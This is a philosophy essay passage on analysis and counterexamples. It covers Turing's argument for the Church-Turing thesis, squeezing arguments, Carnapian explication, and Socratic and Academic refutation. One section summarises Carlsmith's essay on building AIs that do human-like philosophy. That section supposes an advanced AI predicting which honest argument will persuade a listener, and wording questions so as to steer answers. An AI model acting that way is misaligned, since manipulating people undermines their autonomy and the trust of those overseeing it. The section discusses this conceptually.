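An earlier definition had also started with a good record. In the 1920s logicians studied the primitive recursive functions, which are built up from counting by repetition, as multiplication repeats addition and raising to a power repeats multiplication. They include nearly all the functions of ordinary arithmetic, but not everything a clerk could calculate. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that is not primitive recursive. A closely related function has the values 1 + 1, 2 × 2, 3³ and so on, where each operation repeats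 the one before. Its fourth value has more than 10^153 digits, and it eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function.

A general recipe also produces counterexamples like Ackermann's. A clerk lists the definitions of all the primitive recursive functions in order. To find the value of a new function for the number n, the clerk calculates the value of the nth function on the list for n and adds 1. For every n, the new function differs from the nth function at n, so it isn't on the list, but the clerk can always calculate it.

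Kleene later recalled that he tried this recipe on Church's definition as soon as he heard of it. The recipe failed because some of the definitions that Church allowed never produce a value for certain numbers, and a clerk has no general way to exclude them, so the calculation of the new function might never end. Kleene became a supporter of the thesis overnight. The recipe was a severe test because it refutes any definition whose functions a clerk can list and always calculate. Passing it was better evidence for the thesis than showing that Church's definition covered another hundred ordinary functions.

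Even so, Turing's student Robin Gandy pointed out that some genius might one day invent an entirely new sort of calculation, and the analysis's survival so far can't rule that out.

Kleene's survey also cited the agreement between definitions. Emil Post had independently devised an account very like Turing's, and later definitions by other logicians, some of which look quite different, pick out the same functions. This suggests that the logicians had found a natural category. It also means that these definitions aren't rivals. Church's and Turing's can't differ on any function, even one nobody has examined, whereas Goldman's causal account of knowledge and the defeasibility theory differ on the case of Henry and the barn.

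But proving that several definitions are equivalent doesn't prove them right. If one of them leaves out something a clerk can calculate, they all do. Georg Kreisel, a logician who thought the agreement gave the thesis little support, asked "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" The agreement is also easy to misapply. The computer scientist Allen Newell took it to show what any machine could do, although the definitions were meant to capture what people can do by rote.

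### Gödel's change of mind

In 1934 Gödel defined the recursive functions that Church later used. *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) reproduces a footnote in which Church credited Gödel with raising the question of how these functions relate to effective calculability. But Gödel doubted at the time that his definition covered every kind of recursion. When Church suggested that the calculable functions were the λ-definable ones, Gödel found this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", Church told Kleene in a November 1935 letter. Gödel thought it might be better to state axioms expressing the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and see what followed from them.

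Gödel had no such doubts about Turing's analysis, which he called correct "beyond any doubt". Kleene had the impression that Gödel accepted Church's thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. Yet Turing's machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions, so any counterexample to Turing's proposal would also have been a counterexample to Church's, and a test based only on counterexamples would have rated the two equally. Gödel must have been responding to something else, probably Turing's account of what a mechanical procedure is, as his remark that Turing had brought logicians "to the right perspective" suggests. Church, too, said that Turing's version made the connection with the ordinary notion "evident immediately".

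Church had offered his own argument, but it had a gap. He considered functions whose values one can prove step by step in a system of logic with effectively calculable rules. He showed that these functions are recursive if the rules are recursive. But he simply interpreted "effectively calculable" rules as recursive ones, which assumes the thesis for single steps. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg calls this the "stumbling block" in Church's argument. Turing avoided it by asking what a person can do in a single step.

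### Turing's argument

Suppose a clerk is adding 478 and 256 on squared paper. Turing's argument starts from the clerk's limitations.

- **Symbols.** The clerk can tell only finitely many symbols apart. If there were infinitely many, all small enough to fit in a square, some would look almost exactly alike. The clerk doesn't need more, because strings of symbols can do the work of new ones, as ten digits do for all the whole numbers.
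- **Observation.** The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing pointed out that a reader can recognise a theorem by its number at a glance if the number is short. But to check a reference to Theorem 157767733443477, the reader would have to compare the figures one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. Seeing more squares therefore takes more steps, and each step can move the clerk's attention only a limited distance.
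- **States of mind.** What the clerk does next depends on the squares in view and on the clerk's state of mind. In addition, all that matters about the state of mind is whether there is a 1 to carry. Turing argued that only finitely many states matter in any calculation, for much the same reason that there are only finitely many symbols.

The clerk's work also breaks down into simple operations, each of which changes at most one symbol. Given these limits, a finite table can specify everything the clerk does. When the clerk reaches the 7 and the 5 with a 1 to carry, the clerk follows the table by writing 3 and carrying 1. With two states of mind and 10 × 10 pairs of digits, 200 lines cover every column that has no blanks. In general, a clerk who uses s symbols, sees B squares at a time and has n relevant states of mind can face at most n × s^B situations.

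A machine that scans B squares at once can follow this table if it has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine scans only one square at a time, but it can scan the B squares in turn and use extra states to record their contents. So a Turing machine can do whatever the clerk does.

Turing used a second version of the argument to answer the possible objection that a state of mind is much richer than a setting of levers and wheels. In this version, the clerk does one step at a time, then goes away and forgets the work. The clerk must therefore leave a note that explains how to do the next step and write the next note. These notes replace the states of mind, and a machine can follow them.

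Gödel later objected that Turing had ignored the mind's constant development, which might let the number of its states grow without limit. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that no mind can do more than a machine. It is less damaging to Turing's thesis, because a clerk who has to develop new mental powers to finish a calculation is no longer just following fixed rules.

Turing's argument covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, which no list of examined functions could do. If Gandy's genius invents a new sort of calculation that stays within Turing's limits, a Turing machine can carry it out. If the calculation breaks one of those limits, we can ask whether a clerk could do it by rote. Van Fraassen's worry about the best of a bad lot doesn't arise in its usual form, because Turing did not reach his conclusion by eliminating rivals.

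Gandy said that Turing had "outlined a proof" of the theorem that the thesis is true if this account of how clerks work is correct. One can still question the account. For instance, Turing replaced sheets of paper with a tape and expected his readers to agree that nothing essential was lost. Gandy thought Turing had argued this point much too briefly.

### Squeezing arguments

The logician Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, agrees that the tape is too restrictive, because people doing real calculations insert extra pages and throw old ones away. He avoids the problem with a kind of argument Kreisel introduced in the 1960s, now called a squeezing argument. It places an informal concept between two exact conditions and has three premises.

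1. Everything that meets the narrow condition falls under the informal concept.
2. Everything that falls under the informal concept meets the wide condition.
3. Everything that meets the wide condition also meets the narrow one.

If all three are true, the concept and the two conditions apply to exactly the same things. Dean and Kurokawa (2021) explain in *On the methodology of informal rigour* that premises 1 and 2 rest on informal arguments, while premise 3 needs a mathematical proof. Premise 3 is usually the one missing. Smith (2010) gives the example of "tall" in *Squeezing arguments*. Any man over seven feet is tall, and any tall man is over five feet, but plenty of men over five feet are not over seven.

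Kreisel's own example was logical validity, which means being true, or preserving truth, purely because of logical form. In Smith's version, the narrow condition is that an argument in first-order logic has a proof in a standard system. The wide condition is that we can't make its premises true and its conclusion false by reinterpreting it as an argument about whole numbers. For example, "Some clerks are tired, and Ana is a clerk, so Ana is tired" is invalid, because its premises are true and its conclusion is false if we read "clerk" as "even number", "tired" as "divisible by four" and "Ana" as 2.

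Premise 3 follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem. If an argument has no counterexample in the whole numbers, it has a proof. The absence of counterexamples does establish something positive here, but only if there are none at all. A long search that finds none would not be enough.

To squeeze effective calculability, Smith takes being recursive as the narrow condition, so premise 1 is the easy half of the thesis. He bases the wide condition on a very general kind of procedure that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii described in the 1950s. Such a procedure has finitely many symbols and instructions, but its workspace can be any network of cells in which each cell has a limited number of links. Each step rewrites one patch of the network, and may rearrange its links, before moving a limited distance to the next patch.

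The limits can be as large as we like, so a single step could rewrite a patch the size of a galaxy. No clerk could do that, but premise 2 requires only that the wide condition include everything a clerk can do. For premise 3, everything is finite at each stage, so we can represent the whole workspace by a single number. Recursive functions can then calculate how that number changes from step to step, so every function that such a procedure computes is recursive.

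In an exchange with Richard Heck, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), Chow noted that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematical, because someone still has to affirm how the informal concept relates to the exact ones. In this case, one must judge that no rote procedure could break the limits in the wide condition.

We also need judgement earlier, to decide which informal concept to squeeze. Peter Smith points out that our first ideas about what people "can compute" leave open whether we mean people or machines, and whether the calculation has to be practicable. Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word we understand well enough despite unclear cases such as rhubarb. Smith's argument begins only after we have settled on the concept of what an agent with limited abilities, but unlimited time and paper, can compute by following step-by-step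 rules. Settling on this concept is partly explication, the philosophical term for making a vague concept more exact.

### Proof or propaganda?

Smith concludes that the squeezing argument deserves to be called a proof as much as other accepted arguments that connect informal and formal concepts. Elliott Mendelson had made a similar point about the easy half of the thesis, which logicians regard as proved even though it mentions an informal concept. Others have tried to carry out Gödel's suggestion about axioms. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of Church's thesis from four axioms about step-by-step procedures. *Exact Exploration* (2024) strengthens this approach by showing that the formal machines can imitate each step of an algorithm without using operations that the algorithm lacks.

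The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Dershowitz and Gurevich's version never mentions effective calculability. If it did, the proof would convince only people who already accepted that the axioms describe effective calculability correctly, and the claim that they do would be another unproved thesis. Turing himself thought that every argument for his thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition. In 1954 he wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

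*In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, by Bringsjord and Sundar G., raises three objections to Smith's argument. One of the two writers had already argued that the thesis is false as well as unprovable, because human minds can compute things that no Turing machine can. Even if minds can do this, it refutes the thesis only if they do it by following fixed rules without insight.

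The encyclopedia seems right that nobody has proved the thesis from mathematically certain premises. But Turing and Smith have made it much easier to assess. A doubter can now ask whether a clerk working by rote could distinguish infinitely many symbols, or take in an unlimited number of squares at a glance, rather than guess whether some unknown function might be a counterexample. It is hard to believe that a clerk could do either.

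### Concepts that resist the method

Turing exploited the fact that rote calculation comes in steps, and we can say a good deal about what a person can do in one step. Most philosophical concepts don't seem to have this structure. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) describes the analysis of computability as a rare success and shows how hard it is to repeat, even for the closely related concept of feasible computation.

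Computer scientists often count a problem as feasible if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. Ladha and colleagues repeat Turing's argument with a clerk who has only a feasible amount of time and paper. They get a Turing machine that runs for a feasible number of steps, but nothing in the argument shows that "feasible" means "polynomial". What counts as feasible also depends on the purpose. In one branch of computer science, even reading the whole input counts as infeasible.

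Knowledge looks harder still. We could try to squeeze it between a narrow condition, such as having proved something from obvious truths, and a wide one, such as having a true belief. Radford would reject even the wide condition, because he thought Albert knew the date of the queen's death without believing it. The gap between the conditions is also very large, and it contains both Ana's belief that the train has left and the belief of Gettier's Smith about the coins. To close it, we would have to loosen the narrow condition until it included Ana's belief and tighten the wide one until it excluded Smith's. We would then need to know what distinguishes the two cases, which is what we wanted to learn from an analysis of knowledge.

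## When a concept should be revised

The cases of Radford's Albert and Gettier's Smith make it hard to describe the concept of knowledge we already have. But we can also ask whether to keep that concept or adopt a better one. Philosophers call the work of assessing and improving concepts conceptual engineering.

Counterexamples can't show whether a new concept would be better than the old one. Suppose someone proposes to replace an ordinary concept C with a new one, R. If R and C differ in a case where everyone agrees how C applies, that case is a counterexample to the claim that C is R, even if R would be an improvement. Judging proposals by counterexamples would therefore penalize an improvement as much as a mistake.

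A revised concept R may instead agree with the original concept C in every settled case and decide only the cases that C leaves open, such as whether rhubarb is a vegetable. We can usually decide these cases in many ways, and none of the resulting revisions has a counterexample. Testing for counterexamples would therefore reject every revision that changes a settled verdict, and it couldn't help us choose among the rest.

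The reviser could recommend using R instead of C without claiming that C is R. No case can make a recommendation false, so a lack of counterexamples doesn't support it either.

### Fish without whales

Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of such replacements, which he called explication, in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). In his main example, the everyday word "fish" once meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so it covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls Piscis. It covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills. Whales are a counterexample to the claim that "fish" used to mean Piscis.

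Carnap required four things of a replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most cases, although he allowed considerable differences. Piscis still covers herring and trout, so it meets this requirement. The replacement should also be exact, with explicit rules that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, so that we can use it to state many general truths. Finally, it should be as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap gave simplicity the least weight and used it mainly to choose between concepts that seemed equally fruitful.

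Carnap pointed out that zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept of fish that included whales and seals and so stayed closer to ordinary usage. They chose the narrower concept, Piscis, because it was more fruitful. Animals that live in water have little else in common, so knowing that an animal belongs to Piscis lets us predict much more about its heart and circulation than knowing that it lives in water. Judging the two concepts by their counterexamples would have favoured the less useful one, because it matched the old verdict that whales are fish.

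Weatherson also discussed whales, but he thought that people who called them fish were saying something false. On that view, a correct definition never had to match their verdict. Carnap held that they were right, given what they meant by the word. On his account, discoveries about animals prompted zoologists to change a rule of language rather than correct a false belief, and the zoologists had good reason to adopt a definition that conflicts with a true verdict. It is hard to tell who is right about the old speakers, but the zoologists didn't need to settle that before revising the definition.

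Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether a replacement for a concept is correct, because the old concept is too inexact to settle the matter. We can ask only whether the replacement is satisfactory, and whether another would be better. Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that the answer depends on the theory in which the new concept will be used. The everyday concept of a fish is perfectly good for fishmongers. Several replacements for the same concept may also be adequate.

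In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict. A fruitful replacement lets us discover things we would not have discovered with the old concept, so the new concept must differ from the old one in some way. They conclude that explication is inherently paradoxical. This seems too strong, because Turing's analysis changed hardly any settled verdict about what a clerk can calculate, yet it let logicians prove things about every possible method at once. The conflict is serious only when the most useful boundary lies far from the old one, as it did for the concept of fish, which once included whales.

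### Replacing one concept with two

Sometimes the best replacement for a concept is a pair of concepts. Carnap reached this conclusion about "confirms", as in "the data confirm the theory", while trying to solve a problem Carl Hempel had raised in 1945. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes it, truisms about confirmation, taken together, seem to imply that every statement confirms every other.

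Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and the first lands heads. This supports the claim that both coins land heads, because it raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2. Evidence that supports a claim also seems to support whatever follows from it. If both coins land heads, then the second one does, so the first toss would support the claim that the second coin lands heads. That is absurd, because the first toss has no effect on the second.

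Carnap's solution was to distinguish two relations between a hypothesis H and evidence E:

- E incrementally confirms H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H).
- E absolutely confirms H if P(H given E) is greater than some fixed threshold, such as 0.9.

Heads on the first toss confirms "both coins land heads" only incrementally, because it raises the probability to 1/2, which is below the threshold for absolute confirmation. The principle that evidence confirming a claim also confirms whatever follows from it holds only for absolute confirmation. Separating the two concepts therefore blocks the absurd conclusion that heads on the first toss confirms heads on the second.

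The distinction also matters for analyses that have survived counterexamples. In the toy problem about Ana and the last train, the five verdicts confirmed the justified true belief analysis incrementally but not absolutely, because they made it more probable but still left it very unlikely to be correct. Two philosophers could argue about whether survival "confirms" an analysis without noticing that they mean different things by the word. A critic could also produce counterexamples to either of Carnap's definitions as an analysis of the ordinary word, because scientists use "confirms" in both ways.

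In *Truth, the liar, and relativism*, Kevin Scharp proposes a similar division of truth, which he considers an inconsistent concept. Two principles seem to govern it. The first is that if snow is white, then "snow is white" is true. The second is that if "snow is white" is true, then snow is white. A review of Scharp's 2013 book *Replacing Truth* explains why these principles cause trouble for the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then by the second principle it is false. If it is false, then by the first it is true.

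In ordinary logic, any consistent definition of truth must violate one of these principles for some sentence. A critic who insists on both can therefore refute every such definition. These refutations would look much like the long series of failed analyses of knowledge, so we could not tell from them alone that the fault lay in the concept rather than in the definitions.

Scharp's replacements are ascending truth, which obeys only the first principle, and descending truth, which obeys only the second. If the sentence "This sentence is not descending true" were descending true, then by the second principle it would not be, so it is not descending true. That is what the sentence says, but we can't infer that it is descending true, because that step needs the first principle. The contradiction therefore doesn't arise. Scharp thinks that people can keep using "true" in most situations, and that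 only certain theories need the replacements.

Other logicians keep the concept of truth and say that the liar sentence is neither true nor false, or that it is both. *Irreplaceable truth* (2024) objects instead that Scharp's substitutes can't explain what he wants them to explain, for example in theories of meaning. If this is right, the objection is serious even though it is not a counterexample to a definition, because a replacement for truth has to be useful in the theories that relied on truth.

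### What a concept is for

To judge whether a replacement works, we need to know what we want the concept to do. Haslanger (2000) starts her inquiry here in *Gender and Race*. She notes that someone who asks "What is knowledge?" may want to describe our concept, or to find out what kind of thing, if any, our talk of knowledge refers to. They may also want to know why we have such a concept at all, and which concept would best serve that purpose.

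Haslanger wanted concepts of gender and race that would help people understand and fight injustice. On her definition, roughly, a woman is someone whom society subordinates in some respect because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. A critic could object that some females might not be subordinated in this way. Haslanger accepts this but says such females "are not counterexamples to the analysis", because she designed it to pick out the people who suffer a particular kind of injustice. She hopes one day there will be no women in this sense, though there will still be females.

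Haslanger's definition of "woman" would face an obvious counterexample if it were meant to describe what English speakers mean by the word. She says her priority is to revise what we mean, not to capture it. Particular cases can still count against the definition, since she thinks we should ask whether excluding someone conflicts with the values behind the inquiry. Leaving out people who suffer the injustice the definition was meant to identify would be a good reason to change it.

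Edward Craig (1990) asked what the concept of knowledge is for. Kusch and McKenna (2018) set out his answer in *The genealogical method in epistemology*. Craig imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information. If a villager needs to know whether a tiger is approaching, someone at the top of a tree is a good person to ask. Villagers therefore need a way to mark out informants who are honest, within reach, and likely enough to be right for the purpose at hand. Craig hypothesized that the concept of knowledge grew out of this need.

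At first, it might not matter whether an informant was right by luck. But once villagers start recommending informants to others, who may have more at stake, they need higher standards. An informant would have to be very reliable, not just right by luck, to satisfy even the most demanding inquirer. So Craig's account can explain why Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge.

Craig's account can also make sense of Albert, who gives the right date for the queen's death without believing it, because he is still useful to ask. Craig thought that good informants typically have several features, but that the concept of knowledge can still be useful when some are missing. If he is right, any fixed list of necessary and sufficient conditions is likely to have a counterexample.

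Other philosophers have proposed different functions for the concept of knowledge, such as marking when an inquiry can stop or identifying facts we can rely on when we act. Mikkel Gerken objects to such accounts with the example of two friends discussing history. One remarks that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun. Both friends already know that it does, so neither needs Galileo as an informant. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept can have several functions, as a Swiss Army knife does, and that nobody has worked out a rival account in as much detail as Craig's.

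The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open which function should guide a revision. More than one hypothesis about a concept's function can fit the way people use it, just as many analyses can fit the same verdicts. The concept of knowledge, for example, might serve to identify good informants or to mark when inquiry can stop. A good informant is usually someone whose answer allows us to stop inquiring, so most uses of "know" fit both accounts. The two functions differ in the case of a hermit who has found water and will never tell anyone, because the hermit can stop looking but is no use as an informant.

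### Changing the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving typical philosophical problems. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Someone who asks whether Smith has knowledge, and is told that he does under a new definition, may also feel that the answer changes the subject.

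Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and confused. He thought that a problem that disappears once we state it precisely was never a real problem. He was right about the puzzle over confirmation, which came from confusing two concepts. But Gettier's question about Smith does not obviously depend on a confusion, and someone who asked it would need a reason to drop it.

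Carnap also thought that a new concept could serve the same purposes as the old one. Similarly, Haslanger thinks we may change what a word means if its central functions stay the same, for instance if it still helps explain the main phenomena people used it to describe. This reply works only if we can identify the central functions, and the dispute over Craig's account shows how hard that can be.

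The philosopher Herman Cappelen appeals to sameness of topic instead. If a sailor in 1700 said that fish were scarce in the North Sea, and a zoologist says so today, we would ordinarily report that they had said the same thing, even though the sailor counted whales as fish and the zoologist doesn't. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts that this reply answers an objection based on such everyday reports, but argues that it fails against a parallel objection with a philosophical motivation. Belleri, in *‘You’re changing the subject’*, finds that the replies she discusses all rely on a loose notion of subject matter, so an objector can always insist on a strict one.

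Whether the loose notion is good enough seems to depend on why someone asked the question. Suppose a farmer asks whether Henry knows there is a barn by the road. If the farmer only wants to decide whether to trust Henry's directions, a new concept designed for rating informants may serve better than the ordinary concept of knowledge. If the farmer wants to understand the ordinary concept, the new one will not help, however useful it is for other purposes. Haslanger acknowledges that revisers risk answering questions nobody was asking.

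### Revision as an excuse

Strawson worried that revisers would fail to answer the original question. They could also use revision to avoid ever being wrong. Suppose an epistemologist has argued for years that knowledge is justified true belief. When a student shows her Gettier's paper, she says that she was only recommending a better concept. Her reply isn't absurd, since Brun lists justified-true-belief accounts among his examples of explication. But she could give the same reply to any counterexample to any definition, including the one with an exception for Phobos. As with hedging, she would be protecting her thesis by reducing its content, because it would no longer rule out anything about what people already call knowledge.

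An honest reviser could follow Popper's advice and say, before anyone objects, whether she is describing a concept or replacing it, and which settled verdicts she intends to change. Carnap's procedure makes this easier, because it begins by clarifying the old concept with examples. Before explaining "salt" as sodium chloride, for instance, we should say that we mean the salt people use at home, not the wider class of substances that chemists call salts. If the epistemologist had given such examples, her students could check whether she was now talking about something else.

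A philosopher who proposes a new concept should also say what it is for and what would show that it had failed. Piscis, the concept of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, would have failed if those animals had turned out to have as little else in common as animals that live in water. Zoologists would then have had no reason to prefer it to the old concept, which included whales. A fair test compares the new concept with the old one and with other replacements.

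If the epistemologist says that her concept is for identifying reliable informants, Smith's case again counts against it, this time because anyone who asked him who would get the job would hear the wrong name. She could answer that such cases are rare and that her concept is easier to apply than its more complicated successors. People could then investigate how often each concept leads inquirers to rely on someone they shouldn't, rather than argue only about whether Smith "really" knows.

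If she decides to say that Smith "knows", she can't infer from this that he is as reliable as people who know things in the old sense. A new word would help prevent this mistake. Haslanger adds a political condition for taking over an existing word, since changing the meaning of a word such as "woman" or "race" can affect the people it describes. Whether such a change is justified depends on its goals and effects, including unintended ones.

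### Extending a concept to new cases

Zoologists could have kept the old concept of a fish, but sometimes people have to decide whether a concept covers something new. In a 2026 essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that advanced AI systems will face many such decisions, often without human help. He compares the task to out-of-distribution generalisation, the problem of getting a system to behave well in situations unlike those in its training.

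One of Carlsmith's examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks there may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. But we may still care a great deal about how someone extends them, and want them to use our method even if we can't say exactly what it is. He therefore hopes for AI systems that do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is also correct in some absolute sense.

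His main example is manipulation. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. An AI system may one day predict people's reactions far better than parents can predict their children's or advertisers their customers'. Suppose such a system has ten honest arguments for a conclusion and can predict which one will persuade a particular listener. Ordinary practice gives little guidance on whether choosing that argument would be manipulative, because no human speaker has ever had this ability.

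The system can't always solve the problem by asking. The situation may be too complicated for humans to understand, or there may be no time. The system may also foresee that people will give opposite answers depending on how it words the question. Its choice of wording would then raise the same question about manipulation that the system was trying to settle.

Training on counterexamples would be of limited help here. It could eliminate a definition of manipulation that leaves out brainwashing, but it would not rule out any way of extending the concept to the new cases. If no fact settles those cases, people who gave verdicts on them would be deciding how to extend the concept rather than discovering how it already applied.

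Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced systems will be able to work out how humans would extend a concept. He is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to extend it that way. His suggestions include training them on good examples of people applying a principle to new situations as they arise, and improving our ability to evaluate philosophical reasoning. He admits that evaluation is especially hard in philosophy, where people can see that a consensus has formed but not whether it is right.

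He also limits the claim. We don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI system should not lie about its motives or kill people. Many philosophical mistakes do little lasting harm, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Different people might also endorse different extensions of a concept, even after careful reflection, so developers would still have to decide whose judgement the system should follow.

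Carlsmith's standard of what humans would endorse on reflection is hardest to apply to the concept of manipulation. If a system could lead people to approve of either answer to whether a new case counts as manipulation, their approval would be poor evidence that it had extended the concept well. Someone would first have to judge whether the system had manipulated them into approving.

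## Whether refutation alone leads to scepticism

When every definition of a concept has failed, people can revise the concept or conclude that nobody can find out what the thing is. The best early evidence about whether constant refutation leads people to that conclusion comes from the Academy, the school Plato founded in Athens. From about 268 BCE, its leaders spent nearly two centuries arguing against other people's theses. They became famous for the view that nothing can be known and that people should therefore suspend judgement.

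### How Socrates refuted people

The Academy took its method from Socrates, or at least from the Socrates of Plato's dialogues. Scholars call the method the elenchus, from a Greek word that often means refutation. *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of the scholarship, sets out Gregory Vlastos's 1983 account of it. In outline, the steps are as follows.

1. Someone asserts a thesis, p, that Socrates thinks is false.
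2. Socrates gets the person to agree to some further premises, such as q and r.
3. He argues, and the person agrees, that q and r together imply that p is false.
4. He claims to have proved that p is false and its opposite true.

In Plato's *Charmides*, the young Charmides says that sound-mindedness, one of the Greek virtues, is restraint. Socrates gets him to agree that sound-mindedness is always fine and that restraint sometimes isn't. It follows that sound-mindedness is not restraint.

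But Charmides could have kept his definition and taken back one of the premises. The contradiction means only that the definition and the two premises cannot all be true. This rules out one of the eight possible combinations of truth and falsity, and the definition is true in three of the other seven. Socrates shows only that a thesis conflicts with premises he has not argued for, yet in the *Gorgias* he speaks as if he had proved his own view. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus".

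A counterexample shows that some claims conflict, but it doesn't settle which one to give up. In Gettier's case, the claims are that knowledge is justified true belief, that Smith has a justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and that Smith doesn't know this. Most philosophers gave up the first claim. Those who think a justified belief must be true give up the second, because Smith inferred his belief from a false one. Weatherson considered giving up the third. So anyone who says that every analysis of knowledge has been refuted has already decided which claims to keep.

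### Could the elenchus establish truths?

Vlastos's solution was that Socrates made two assumptions. The first was that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its falsity. So if Charmides had taken back a premise, Socrates could have found another of Charmides's beliefs that contradicted the definition. The second was that Socrates's own moral beliefs were consistent, since years of argument had exposed no contradiction in them.

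Together these seem to imply that all of Socrates's moral beliefs are true. If one were false, he would also have true beliefs that contradicted it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. The premises he accepted would then be true, and whatever conflicted with them would be false. On this account, surviving enough arguments would establish a belief.

Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected that Socrates could not have learned the first assumption from experience, because the elenchus reveals only that beliefs conflict, not which are true. They also pointed out that a consistent set of beliefs can include a falsehood, since "Socrates is married to Xanthippe" is consistent with "Socrates can fly". Richard Kraut thought the problem Vlastos saw did not exist. Every argument has some premises nobody has argued for, and Kraut thought an argument could still be a proof if its premises were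 compelling enough. Vlastos soon conceded that there is no evidence outside the *Gorgias* that Socrates held the first assumption.

Brickhouse and Smith later suggested that Socrates trusted his premises partly because they had survived repeated testing. This claim is more modest and more believable, but the testing could not detect every error. If everyone Socrates met shared a mistake about courage, and nothing else they believed conflicted with it, no number of conversations would have exposed it.

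In *Plato's Philosopher*, Donald Davidson agreed that the elenchus by itself yields consistency at best. He warned that people who remove a contradiction may end up knowing less than before, since they may throw out a true belief and keep a false one. But he thought that Plato eventually returned to the elenchus as a way of reaching truth through consistency, and Davidson's own theory of interpretation gave him a reason to think it could work. On that theory, we can work out what people believe only by supposing that they are mostly right about the world. If someone seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have misunderstood them. Everyone therefore has many true beliefs, and a false belief is likely to conflict with some of them.

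This is a better reason than Socrates could have drawn from his experience, but it applies to a person's beliefs as a whole. Someone who is right about trains, coins and the weather could still have a false theory of knowledge that conflicts with none of those beliefs.

### Refuting the claim to know

Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, argues that Socrates was not trying to prove theses false. In the *Laches*, Socrates and the general Laches discuss what courage is and arrive at the definition that it is wise endurance. Socrates then asks whether people who dive into wells without training are braver than expert divers. According to Benson, Socrates can use the premise that the untrained divers are braver provided only that Laches knowingly accepts it. But Laches accepts the definition too, so Socrates has no more reason to reject the definition than to reject the premise.

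Socrates can still conclude that Laches doesn't know what courage is, because he assumes that a person who knows about something has consistent beliefs about it. Benson counts 34 people who talk with Socrates in these dialogues, and Socrates examines some claim to wisdom in 21 of them. None of the 21 turns out to be wise, and only seven accept that they are ignorant.

Benson accepts that arguments of this form can refute a thesis if the premises are more credible than the thesis. He denies only that Socrates looked for such premises. Most epistemologists find it more credible that Smith lacks knowledge than that knowledge is justified true belief, so Gettier's case can refute that analysis in a way that the elenchus, as Benson interprets it, cannot refute a thesis. The 21 failures show something about 21 people, but not that courage has no definition or that nobody could ever know it.

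### Arcesilaus

Arcesilaus led the Academy from about 268 BCE until his death around 241. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius says in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition) that Arcesilaus was the first to suspend judgement because opposing arguments contradicted each other. Diogenes also reports that some people gave this as the reason he never wrote a book. In a passage translated in *The main primary Sources for Academic and Pyrrhonian Skepticism*, Cicero reports that Socrates had claimed to know at least that he knew nothing, and that Arcesilaus denied knowing even that.

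Refuting a thesis doesn't normally lead to suspended judgement. A person who refutes "knowledge is justified true belief" has good reason to believe that knowledge is something else. Arcesilaus needed arguments of equal weight on the other side to bring people to suspend judgement, and Cicero says that he led them away from their opinions in this way.

Arcesilaus's best-known target was Zeno, the founder of Stoicism. Zeno held that some perceptions represent their objects so exactly that they could not be false. Arcesilaus seems to have replied with cases such as twins, eggs and dreams. However clearly you see one twin, you could have had an exactly similar view of the other and taken him for his brother. If so, no perception meets Zeno's standard. Since the Stoics also held that a wise person accepts nothing less secure, it follows that a wise person should suspend judgement about everything.

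Nearly every premise in this argument came from the Stoics, so scholars disagree about whether Arcesilaus accepted the conclusion or merely showed the Stoics that they had to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) sets out the dispute. Those who think he had only a method point out that he followed Socrates in arguing from other people's beliefs, and that he attacked other parts of the Stoic theory on which this argument depends. But most of the main ancient sources, and his Stoic contemporary Chrysippus, say that he favoured suspending judgement about everything. If he had no commitments, his lifelong practice of refuting people is also hard to explain.

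If Arcesilaus held his scepticism as a doctrine, he believed that nothing can be known and that it is rash to accept what one doesn't know. Thorsrud (2018), in *Arcesilaus*, points out that Arcesilaus would then have had to admit that he knew neither of these things, and that it was rash to believe them.

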